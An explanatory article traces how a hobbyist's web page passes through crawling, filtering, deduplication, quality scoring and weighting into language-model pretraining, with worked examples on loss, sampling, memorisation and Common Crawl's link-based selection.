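# How Training Decides Which Web Pages Shape a Language Model, and Who Sets the Weights

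## How does a web page become part of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To build one, developers gather a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. They run the model on this text and repeatedly adjust it so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and web pages supply much of its text.

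The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and curate the raw text before pretraining begins. They can't review billions of documents one by one, so they write rules, train small scoring programs and set the proportions of text from different sources. Software then applies those decisions to pages that no one on the project will look at.

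### One page, from crawl to training mix

Suppose a cyclist has put up a page of about 750 words on how to regrease an old three-speed hub. Outsiders can see little of how such a page gets into a commercial model. The process is easier to follow for Olmo 3, a family of models, because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for nearly every step.

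First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to reach the page. The Olmo team used Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of the web. Common Crawl's archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 such archives, running to the end of 2024. Many of these documents are repeat copies of a page, saved on later visits.

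Software then strips out the page's code and keeps the readable text. Next, simple rules remove the cyclist's page if its address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, or if its text is too short, too long, heavily repetitive, largely symbols, or not in English. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, cut the total further, to 9.7 billion. When several documents are nearly identical, the Olmo procedure keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If another site copies the cyclist's article under a new header and the crawler saves that copy after the original, the procedure keeps the copy and discards the original.

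Next, one small classifier assigns the page to one of 24 topics, and another scores its quality by how closely the text resembles examples the team picked as good. The team splits each topic into 20 quality tiers, making 480 buckets, and decides how often to draw from each. In one example, Ettinger and colleagues discard the bottom 40% of pages and train on the top 5% for seven epochs, or full passes. The team sets these rates separately for each topic, so the same middling score may be enough to include a page about software but not one about bicycles.

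Web pages supply 4.51 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the final mix. The team counts 3.15 billion web documents in the mix, about a third of the 9.67 billion in the deduplicated pool. The share of distinct pages is probably lower, because the count seems to include repeats, since the number of code files rises from 167 million in the pool to 526 million in the mix.

Another team could easily have treated the same page differently. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, also from Common Crawl. The team first removed exact copies, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applied a blocklist, which left 39.1 billion. Their loosened rules kept 34.2 billion of those, while the conventional thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion. If the cyclist had written only 40 words, the usual 50-word minimum would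 have excluded the page, but Meituan's 25-word minimum would have let it through. The team then used a scoring model to cut the collection to 23.2 billion documents, removed more duplicates to reach 6.4 billion, and drew its sample from those.

Commercial developers seem to follow much the same steps. In an overview of its privacy practices, OpenAI lists data collection, a first filtering of known spam sites and personal-data aggregators, deduplication, a second filtering with its own tool, pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, adds that the material includes data from partners and text that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The help page gives no document counts, so readers can't use it to estimate the cyclist's page's chance of being included.

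### What training does with the text

A model starts pretraining with parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, that produce more or less random predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. (Engineers also call parameters "weights". These are a different thing from sampling weights, which are the shares of training text that developers draw from each source.)

If the cyclist's text reads "pack the bearings with" and the next token is "grease", an untrained model might give "grease" a probability of one in fifty thousand. The training program converts that probability into a penalty, called the loss, which grows as the probability shrinks. It then calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

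> new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

If a parameter is 0.5000, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001 (all invented for illustration), training changes the parameter to 0.4998, a step called a gradient update. After the update, the model gives "grease" a slightly higher probability in that context. Its predictions in other contexts also shift a little, because they use many of the same parameters.

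In real training, the program averages the gradients over a batch of documents before each step, and a common method called Adam also rescales the step using a record of earlier gradients, as the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains. The cyclist's text therefore changes the parameters together with the rest of its batch, and later batches change them again. Its share of the training data is tiny, since a 750-word page is roughly 1,000 tokens, or about one part in 5.9 billion of the Olmo 3 mix. Seven repeats raise that to about one part in 850 million.

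Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller and more selective mixture, a step called mid-training. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, and ordinary web pages made up a little over a quarter of them. Much of the rest was text written by other models, including quiz questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced from Reddit threads. On a far larger scale, the data company DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for the Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A model could therefore be trained on a rephrased version of the cyclist's instructions that contains none of the original sentences.

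After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and rewards for correct solutions. Gradient updates still change the parameters, but the training material is mostly prompts and responses, so a page about hubs plays little direct part.

### What the model keeps

A trained model consists of its parameters and the code that runs them. Neither contains a list of the pages used in training, and usually no one can identify which parameters hold what a particular page contributed. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that this is an open scientific problem and that the companies aren't withholding the answer.

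A language model also has far too little capacity to store all its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of information about their specific training data per parameter, based on hundreds of models trained on datasets of increasing size. The largest of these had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to bigger models is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model with 32 billion parameters can store about 115 billion bits. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, which leaves about a fiftieth of a bit per token. Storing text word for word takes far more than that, even with good compression.

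Individual cases vary widely around the average, though. OpenAI states on its help page that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This is a fair description of the format, since a model contains no files, but it goes too far as a general claim about content. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match. It also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when given the first sentence. The same procedure recovered nothing close to verbatim from Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

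Researchers say a model has memorised a sequence when training has concentrated so much probability on it that the alternatives have almost none. Repetition in the corpus makes memorisation more likely. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences a model memorises range from 0.1% to 10%, but Lemley and Cooper warn that these figures depend heavily on the model, the data and the test method. A hobby page that appears once seems unlikely to be memorised, although failing to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

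A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because the passage is predictable or the prompt revealed it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose a control that measures the probability the model assigns to comparable text that was not in its training data. They use this measurement to set a threshold, and accept a claim of memorisation only for passages that clear it.

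Courts have begun to disagree about how copyright law applies to trained models. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

### Looking a page up is a separate process

An assistant such as ChatGPT can also search the web while it answers. Software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input along with the user's question. This does not change the model's parameters.

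OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather pages it may use for training, and another, OAI-SearchBot, to gather pages for ChatGPT's search results. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can set different permissions for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt, a small file that lists what crawlers may fetch. The cyclist could refuse training and still appear in search answers, or do the reverse. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both purposes. Other companies also have training crawlers. *From Googlebot to GPTBot*, a survey of crawler traffic by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, includes Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

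OpenAI's search system takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt, while a model that has already finished training doesn't adjust at all. Web search also has its own ranking of sources, so the links beneath a ChatGPT answer are poor evidence of which pages shaped the model's parameters.

### Loss, distribution and target objective

People often confuse three things when they ask what a language model "is trained to do". The loss is the penalty for poor next-token predictions, which gradient updates reduce. The training distribution is the text on which the program computes that loss, defined by which documents are in the corpus and how often each comes up. The target objective is the measure, such as a set of benchmark scores, that developers use to judge whether they chose a good distribution.

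Xu and colleagues put the relation between them into a compact form. Write zᵢ for a document, qᵢ for the probability of drawing it, θ for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and J for the target objective, measured so that lower is better. In an idealised case, where the pool of documents and the probabilities stay fixed and training runs until it can improve no further, there are two nested problems:

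> Training: find θ(q), the parameters that minimise Σ qᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)
>
> Choosing data: find the q that minimises J(θ(q))

The training program solves only the first and takes q as given. Repeating the bicycle page seven times changes q, and therefore the trained parameters, but leaves the formula ℓ and the test J unchanged. The benchmark produces no gradients in pretraining, so it affects the model only through the people who look at the results and change q.

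J is easy to confuse with ℓ because the two can look the same. Developers often define J as the ordinary prediction loss, measured on a different body of text that they want the model to do well on. The Olmo team did something close to this. Pretraining a full-size model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so the team trained many small proxy models, each with 30 million parameters and its own mixture, and measured how well they predicted the text of benchmark tasks. From those results it estimated the best mixture, which heavily favoured science, mathematics and software. When Ettinger and colleagues used test suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding instead, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured whichever ability the suite emphasised, although the proxies were still trained to minimise the same next-token loss.

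## What does the training objective itself decide?

The Olmo team changed what its proxy models became good at without altering the loss. Writing the loss out in full shows how that is possible:

> L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ Σₜ −log p(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens of zᵢ; θ)

As before, zᵢ is a document, qᵢ is the probability of drawing it, and θ is the parameters. xᵢₜ is the document's t-th token. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gives that token. It is about 10.8 when p is one in fifty thousand, 0.69 when p is one half, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The inner sum adds the penalties across one document to give ℓ(zᵢ; θ) from the two nested problems above. The outer sum averages over documents, weighting each by qᵢ. Dividing by N, the average length of a drawn document in tokens, gives a penalty per token and doesn't change which parameters are best.

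In ordinary pretraining, a developer's decisions about sources enter the objective only through q, which is zero for a page on a blocked site and large for a page in a favoured bucket. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, who wrote it or how reliable the author is. If the cyclist had recommended packing the bearings with sand, training would have raised the probability of "sand" by the same rule.

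*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, the statistical task of fitting a probability distribution to data. Any large corpus contains errors and half-truths, and a model that fits the corpus well will reproduce some of them. The paper proves that even training on error-free text leads to errors, most clearly for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid falsehoods, but its loss would be very high because very few documents read like that.

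### Long pages and predictable text

Because the formula adds up penalties token by token, a 10,000-token manual contributes a hundred times as many terms as a 100-token comment that training draws equally often. Developers can choose a different average. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a model for text and images, weights each example by its number of tokens raised to a power α. With α = 1, the ordinary token average, the manual counts a hundred times as much as the comment. With α = ½ it counts ten times as much, and with α = 0 the two count equally. *Youtu-VL 2.0* uses the ordinary average for shorter sequences and α = ½ in the stage with 256,000-token sequences, to stop a few very long documents from dominating. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same choice in post-training, where the order of averaging, set by a single line of code, can make a model's answers more concise or more rambling.

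The effect of each token also depends on how well the model already predicts it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show this by comparing the usual loss with one based on the odds of the correct token, p / (1 − p):

> gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one has an extra factor of 1 − p. This factor is 0.98 at p = 0.02 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. So a copyright notice that has appeared thousands of times in training hardly changes the parameters, while the name of an obscure part on the cyclist's page can change them noticeably.

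Surprising text isn't always useful, though. Typing errors and random serial numbers have low probabilities, but the model may never learn to predict them. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 test tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. It fell markedly for the other 26%, which accounted for most of the improvement in the average loss.

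### Drawing a page more often, or counting it more heavily

A developer who wants a source to have more influence can draw its pages k times as often, or draw them at the old rate and multiply their loss by k. On average these come to the same thing. If q′ is the new set of probabilities, then

> Σ q′ᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) = Σ qᵢ (q′ᵢ / qᵢ) ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

so drawing from q′ has the same expected loss as drawing from q and weighting each document by q′ᵢ / qᵢ. For the favoured source this ratio is k times what it is for every other document. (All the ratios also shrink a little, because probabilities have to sum to one, but that only rescales the whole loss.) Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove the equivalence for training that computes the gradient over the full dataset at every step.

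In practice, the two methods differ because training computes each gradient on a small batch of documents. Suppose a source makes up 1% of the documents and the developer wants it to supply half of the total weight. With loss weights, each of its documents must count about a hundred times as much as any other. Roughly 37% of 100-document batches contain none of them, while others contain two or three, so the source's effect on the parameters varies widely between steps. If the developer changes the sampling instead, nearly every batch contains around 50 of its documents. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the methods in a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with sampling, and the model trained by sampling improved faster. With enough further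 training, the two methods reached the same loss on new sentences.

Sampling has its own drawback, which is that a small source runs out and the model trains on the same text again. In runs that paired Romanian with French, heavy oversampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. It did worse on new Romanian sentences while still fitting the old ones. Repetition also leads to memorisation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that after 128 exposures, a model with 8 billion parameters could reproduce most test passages from Project Gutenberg books almost exactly, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1.

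One update with a weight of 128 would not have quite the same effect as 128 separate exposures. Each exposure raises p, which shrinks the factor 1 − p in the next update. The single large step uses the gradient from before any of this learning, so it can overshoot. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each step, which makes the equivalence even less exact.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, argue that a sampling weight sets both how much of a source the model sees and how strongly errors on that source drive the updates, and that developers might want to control these separately. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general-knowledge text for each token of mathematics. It scored 31.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 27.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Doubling the loss on the maths text, with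 the same training documents, raised these scores to 32.3% and 38.6%. The gain in knowledge is small enough to be noise, but the gain in maths is large. Raising the maths weight further eventually lowered the knowledge score. Sampling and loss weights are therefore roughly equivalent in their effect on the average direction of training, but they can produce different models.

### Ninety pages against ten

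Imagine 100 equally long pages that are identical up to a disputed statement, where 90 state A and 10 state B. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss on that statement is

> −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), to zero gives p = 0.9, where the loss is 0.33. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.47, because its loss on each of the ten B pages would be high. A model that gave A and B equal probability would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the frequencies in the text, whichever statement is true.

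A developer can change those frequencies by changing the sampling or by filtering:

| What the developer does | Ratio of A to B in training | Best prediction for A |
|---|---|---|
| Draws all pages equally | 90 : 10 | 0.90 |
| Draws B pages nine times as often | 90 : 90 | 0.50 |
| Removes 80% of the A pages | 18 : 10 | 18/28, or about 0.64 |

The filter in the last row could be unrelated to the dispute, such as a rule against short lines that happens to remove a forum where most people believe A. Users might not notice the change, because software that always picks the most probable continuation would output A whether its probability was 0.90 or 0.64. The answer would change only if that probability fell below 0.5.

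Some evidence suggests that pretrained models behave roughly like this. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that if a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, simply lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have found such an easy improvement. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. Post-training with reinforcement learning systematically broke this match, so the 0.9 in the example is a prediction about a pretrained model and may not hold for an assistant.

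The example also assumes that nothing earlier on the page distinguishes A pages from B pages. But the B pages might be mostly formal and the A pages mostly chatty. A model could then learn to predict B after formal text and A after chatty text. A source label would make the two kinds of page even easier to tell apart.

It also leaves out everything the model learns from other text. Pages that never mention the dispute might still make one answer more likely, for example by teaching the arithmetic needed to check it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this effect favours the truth. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution his error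 generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it did so in 48.8%, slightly below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, showed much the same contrast. With consistent errors, the model favoured whichever version was more common in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it favoured the false version in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%.

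Krestnikov first explained the advantage over random errors by proposing that correct solutions share a pattern, which makes them easier to learn than a list of unrelated mistakes. The two experiments he designed to confirm this failed to do so, and he no longer treats it as established. Correct answers also beat one consistent false rule of a different kind, at 55.6%, for reasons he can't explain. These are small models trained on artificial problems, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial systems. Still, a myth that many websites repeat in the same form looks more like his consistent errors than his random ones, so the ratio of pages is probably a decent first guess.

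### Judging the choice of data

The outer problem, choosing q to minimise J, has so far assumed a single fixed q. In practice, developers can change the mixture as training goes on, and they have a limited budget. Xu and colleagues give a more general version:

The problem is to choose a data policy that minimises the expected value of J(θ_T), using at most B tokens across all batches. At each step t, the policy sets qₜ, and training draws a batch from qₜ and updates θₜ to θₜ₊₁.

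T is the number of steps, so θ_T is the finished model. The policy is the rule that turns the available documents, and possibly the model's current state, into sampling probabilities. It can be as simple as a fixed list of proportions.

Drawing all 100 pages equally often sets q to 1/100 for each. Selection gives equal probability to the pages it keeps and zero to the rest, so the filter above sets q to 1/28 for 28 pages and to zero for the other 72. Reweighting allows any probabilities that sum to one. For example, drawing each B page nine times as often as each A page sets q to 1/20 for each B page and 1/180 for each A page. Developers usually reweight whole groups, giving every page in a group the same probability, because setting billions of separate values would be impractical. Group weights therefore can't favour the cyclist's page over the other pages in its bucket.

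A curriculum changes q over time, for example by using only A pages at first and only B pages later. This can greatly change the outcome even when the totals stay the same. In the *Beyond Data Schedule* experiments, a model trained on its maths text last scored 36.6% on GSM8K, while one trained on the same amount of maths first scored 0.8%.

None of this determines what J should be. When developers use prediction loss on a chosen body of text, which *Less is More* (2026) describes as a proxy for later capability, someone has to choose that text, and in simple cases that choice determines the best training mixture. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) proves that if the training text and the target text are alike within each domain and differ only in their proportions, the best training mixture has the same proportions as the target. If a developer's target text is half A and half B, the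 best training mixture for the dispute is also half A and half B.

Even with the target text fixed, developers have to decide how to combine the losses on its different parts. Xu and colleagues point out that average loss and worst-group loss can rank the same data differently. Suppose one mixture gives a loss of 2.0 on English and 4.0 on Swahili, and another gives 2.2 and 3.0 (invented figures). If English makes up 95% of the target, the first mixture has the better average, at 2.10 against 2.24, but the second has the better worst-group loss. Experiments can measure all four losses, but how much English performance to give up for better Swahili is a value judgement, which developers make even if they only accept a benchmark suite's default setting.

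These judgements often go unstated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) observes that researchers typically devise a filter, train a model, look at benchmark scores and adjust the filter, which makes the benchmarks an implicit target. The team made the target explicit by ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Across more than 500 models, this method matched the performance of a strong existing filter with less than half the computing power, and improved results on nine of ten tasks. Accuracy can influence training in the same way. If J includes a test of factual questions, developers will tend to choose a q that does well on it. The loss will still contain no term for truth, and the effect will be limited by the test's questions and answer key.

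### Putting weights inside the loss

Developers can also leave q alone and change how much each token counts. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) writes the general form by giving every token its own weight w, which is zero or more:

> Σₜ wₜ × −log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; θ)

Ordinary pretraining sets w to 1 for every token. The best-known alternative is Rho-1, in which Lin and colleagues set w to 1 for some tokens and 0 for the others. They trained a reference model on a small body of text they considered good. They then calculated each token's excess loss, which is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model, and trained only on the 60–70% of tokens with the highest excess. A token with losses of 4.0 and 1.0 has an excess of 3.0 and would probably be kept. A token in a random serial number might have losses of 9.0 and 8.8, so it would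 be dropped, as would a token that both models already predict well. Dropped tokens remain in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Compared with ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, this method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of maths tests from 21.6% to 38.1%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 55.8% to 66.2%. Someone still has to choose which text to favour, because the method judges which tokens are learnable using a reference model trained on half a billion tokens of curated maths material, some of it written by GPT models.

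Several later methods do not use the reference model. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, train only on the tokens where the model's own loss or uncertainty is highest, and report that this saves computing power for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Omitting the reference model takes less computation, but ESLM seems more likely to select noisy tokens, since the persistently unpredictable tokens that Rho-1 was designed to skip also have high losses. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) instead proposes fixed weights based on TF-IDF, a standard search-engine statistic that is high for words common in one document and rare elsewhere.

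Other researchers weight whole documents or domains. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) describes a second model that assigns a weight to each document's loss in every batch. *DataFlex* (2026) mentions one method, ADAPT, that gives more weight to documents resembling a chosen validation set, and another that gives more weight to documents with higher losses. LARE, the automatic method from *Beyond Data Schedule*, instead gives more weight to domains with lower losses, in proportion to one over the square root of the loss. If maths text has a loss of 1 and general text a loss of 4, maths gets twice the weight. In a run on 240 billion tokens, LARE improved scores on five benchmarks by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Researchers report gains from opposite rules, which suggests that they don't yet have a general account of which text deserves more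 weight, and most of the tests involve small models.

At least one released model family does use token weights, but to limit verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) uses a "Goldfish loss", which sets w to zero for about one token in fifty. A calculation on the 50 tokens of context determines which tokens to drop, so a repeated passage loses the same tokens each time and the model is never trained to predict the full sequence. In the Gutenberg experiments, this kept the overlap score below 0.4 under the conditions that made verbatim recall easiest, with no clear loss of ability on other tasks. Developers can also set w to zero for tokens that carry dangerous knowledge, so that the model reads them without learning to produce them.

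## Which pages are collected, and which are dropped by rule?

Sampling and loss weights affect only pages that are in the corpus. If no crawler saved the cyclist's page, or a rule removed it, its sampling probability is zero and later weighting can't change that.

### How Common Crawl picks addresses

At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's archives, according to Common Crawl, which cites Baack's Mozilla Foundation study, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). A conference version, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), explains how the crawler chose pages in 2023, based on Baack's interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer.

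Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which held 25 billion at the time. Each month it adds new addresses from its crawls and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Every address has a score, which goes up if the address is new or the crawler hasn't visited it for a while. The crawler fills a monthly quota with a sample that favours high scores. The score a page needs therefore depends on the size of the quota.

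The score starts from a measure of the whole domain, its harmonic centrality:

> H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

Here v is the domain, the sum runs over every other domain u, and d is the number of links on the shortest route from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1, and a domain two links away adds ½. If twelve small blogs link to the cyclist's site and nobody links to the blogs, the site scores 12. If a cycling magazine that 2,000 other domains link to then adds one link, the score rises by at least 1 + 2,000 × ½, or 1,001. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) tells people who want their sites to be visible to AI that one link from a site in the web's core can count for more than dozens from isolated sites.

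Common Crawl also calculates PageRank, which Google made famous and which gives more weight to links from high-scoring domains. Spammers can inflate PageRank by building many sites that link to each other, so Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page recommends harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate this way. Neither measure accounts for accuracy, and a link from a critic counts as much as one from an admirer. Common Crawl's tools can also compute a variant called TrustRank, which passes scores outward from a hand-picked list of trusted sites. But the engineer Sebastian Nagel, replying to Bertasi (2025) in *Page Rank in 2025*, wrote that TrustRank needs a very clean list, which is hard to get.

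The selection method seems to have changed little since 2023. According to Common Crawl's current documentation, its crawler uses harmonic centrality alongside PageRank. Common Crawl wrote in a July 2026 post that the crawler also estimates how often each page changes and makes fewer and fewer visits to pages that rarely change. A guide to greasing hubs that nobody has edited for ten years would therefore be missing from most monthly archives. The Olmo team, which used 104 archives, would have had a much better chance of finding it than a team that used only a few recent ones.

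Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, about a third of them at new addresses (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The pages come from 33.1 million registered domains, compared with 119.7 million domains in Common Crawl's map of links for June to August. Links partly determine which domains recur from month to month. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), Common Crawl engineers Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano studied the crawls from 2020 to 2025. They found that a model in which every domain has the same chance of capture doesn't fit the data. A better model has a lasting core of well-linked domains, which almost any sensible crawler would keep visiting, and a changing shell that depends on the crawler's settings.

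### What the crawl misses, and who else crawls

Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and contain more junk. The crawler takes only a sample of each domain, so even its copy of Wikipedia is incomplete. It saves web pages but few PDFs, and it cuts files off at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025). Its servers are in the United States, and multilingual sites often send it the English version. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has tried to reduce the English bias by inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

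Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archives, because some large publishers and social networks block its crawler and the crawler limits how fast it loads pages from any one server.

Developers with enough money can collect pages themselves, as OpenAI does with GPTBot. In 2024 Baack also named Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta as other examples. Others buy or license crawls. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a starting pool of 245 billion raw pages for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The pages came from third-party providers and a selected part of Common Crawl. Reflection also used text-recognition software to read a large collection of PDFs.

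### From address to text to thresholds

The first filter is usually a blocklist of web addresses. It blocks whole domains, so it also drops any harmless pages on them.

Text extraction then strips out menus, footers and advertisements. Mistakes at this step are hard to repair later. Reflection wrote its own extraction program because open-source ones often corrupt or drop formulas and code.

A small classifier then identifies the language. Li and colleagues at Meituan, who built CuraWeb, kept a page only if the classifier was more than 50% confident that it was in English. Reflection instead sent non-English pages through a separate set of filters. According to Xu and colleagues, the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 uses separate thresholds for each language.

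The remaining rules count things in the text. Most come from three projects: C4, a corpus Google built in 2019 from a single Common Crawl archive; Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021; and FineWeb, a corpus Hugging Face released in 2024. The thresholds in the table come from Xu and colleagues' survey and from Li and colleagues' list of conventional settings, which largely follow Gopher.

| Rule | What it removes | Typical casualties |
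|---|---|---|
| Length (Gopher) | Pages under 50 or over 100,000 words | Captions, login pages, huge data dumps |
| Mean word length (Gopher) | Pages averaging under 3 or over 10 characters | Lists of codes, long runs of unbroken text |
| Repeated lines (Gopher) | Pages with over 30% duplicated lines | Templates, padded spam |
| Symbols (conventional) | Pages with more than 0.1 symbols per word | Hashtag lists, formulas |
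| Letters (conventional) | Pages with an alphabetic share below 0.8 | Price lists, tables of numbers |
| Bullets (conventional) | Pages with at least 90% bulleted lines | Menus, technical outlines |
| Ellipses (conventional) | Pages with at least 30% of lines ending in "..." | Lists of article teasers |
| Line endings (C4) | Every line that doesn't end in punctuation | Headings, parts lists, verse |
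| Line endings (FineWeb) | Pages with 12% or fewer punctuated lines | Link directories, bare tables |

The two rules on line endings treat the same page differently. Suppose the cyclist's page has 20 lines of sentences and 40 lines of an unpunctuated parts list. C4's rule deletes the parts list and keeps the instructions. FineWeb's rule keeps all 60 lines because a third of them end in punctuation. If only five did, about 8%, FineWeb's rule would remove the whole page, while C4's would keep those five lines. Hugging Face tested the rules one by one and replaced C4's, which removes about 30% of all tokens, with milder filters of its own.

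None of these rules tests whether a page's claims are true, so a page of false claims written in full sentences can pass them all, and an accurate table of bearing sizes may fail several.

### When the standard rules meet technical pages

Reflection ran the usual thresholds, Gopher's web rules, over the mathematics, code and science pages it had already chosen for Beam. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each group. The total is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's training mix.

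The test used only pages that had passed Reflection's own selection, so it doesn't show that the standard rules remove 80–88% of all technical writing on the web. It also relies on Reflection's judgement that the pages were worth keeping, though that judgement seems plausible given how many of the rules penalise symbols, numbers and short lines.

Reflection's alternative was to sort pages by subject before filtering them. Small classifiers tested each page for mathematics, then code, then science and engineering, and assigned it to the first subject whose score passed a threshold. The rest went into an English or a non-English group. For each subject, a language model then scored a random sample of several thousand documents from 0 to 4, and the team searched for rules that removed low-scoring text cheaply:

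> efficiency = (mean score of the kept text − mean score before filtering) / share of tokens removed

If a rule removes 10% of the tokens and raises the mean score from 2.0 to 2.1 (invented numbers), its efficiency is 1. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Software tested thousands of cut-offs, alone and in pairs. Team members read examples of what the best ones would remove and keep, then picked a rule, sometimes changed its threshold, and applied it. They repeated the search on the remaining text until further rules would have removed too much.

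The resulting rules were much stricter for ordinary English pages than for code or science:

| Group | Tokens after removing near-copies | Tokens after the rules | Removed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion | 0.30 trillion | 45.1% |
| Code | 1.17 trillion | 0.96 trillion | 17.9% |
| Science and engineering | 3.99 trillion | 3.38 trillion | 15.4% |
| Other English | 46.96 trillion | 14.87 trillion | 68.3% |

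The fate of the bicycle page might therefore turn on whether a classifier took it for engineering or for a hobby.

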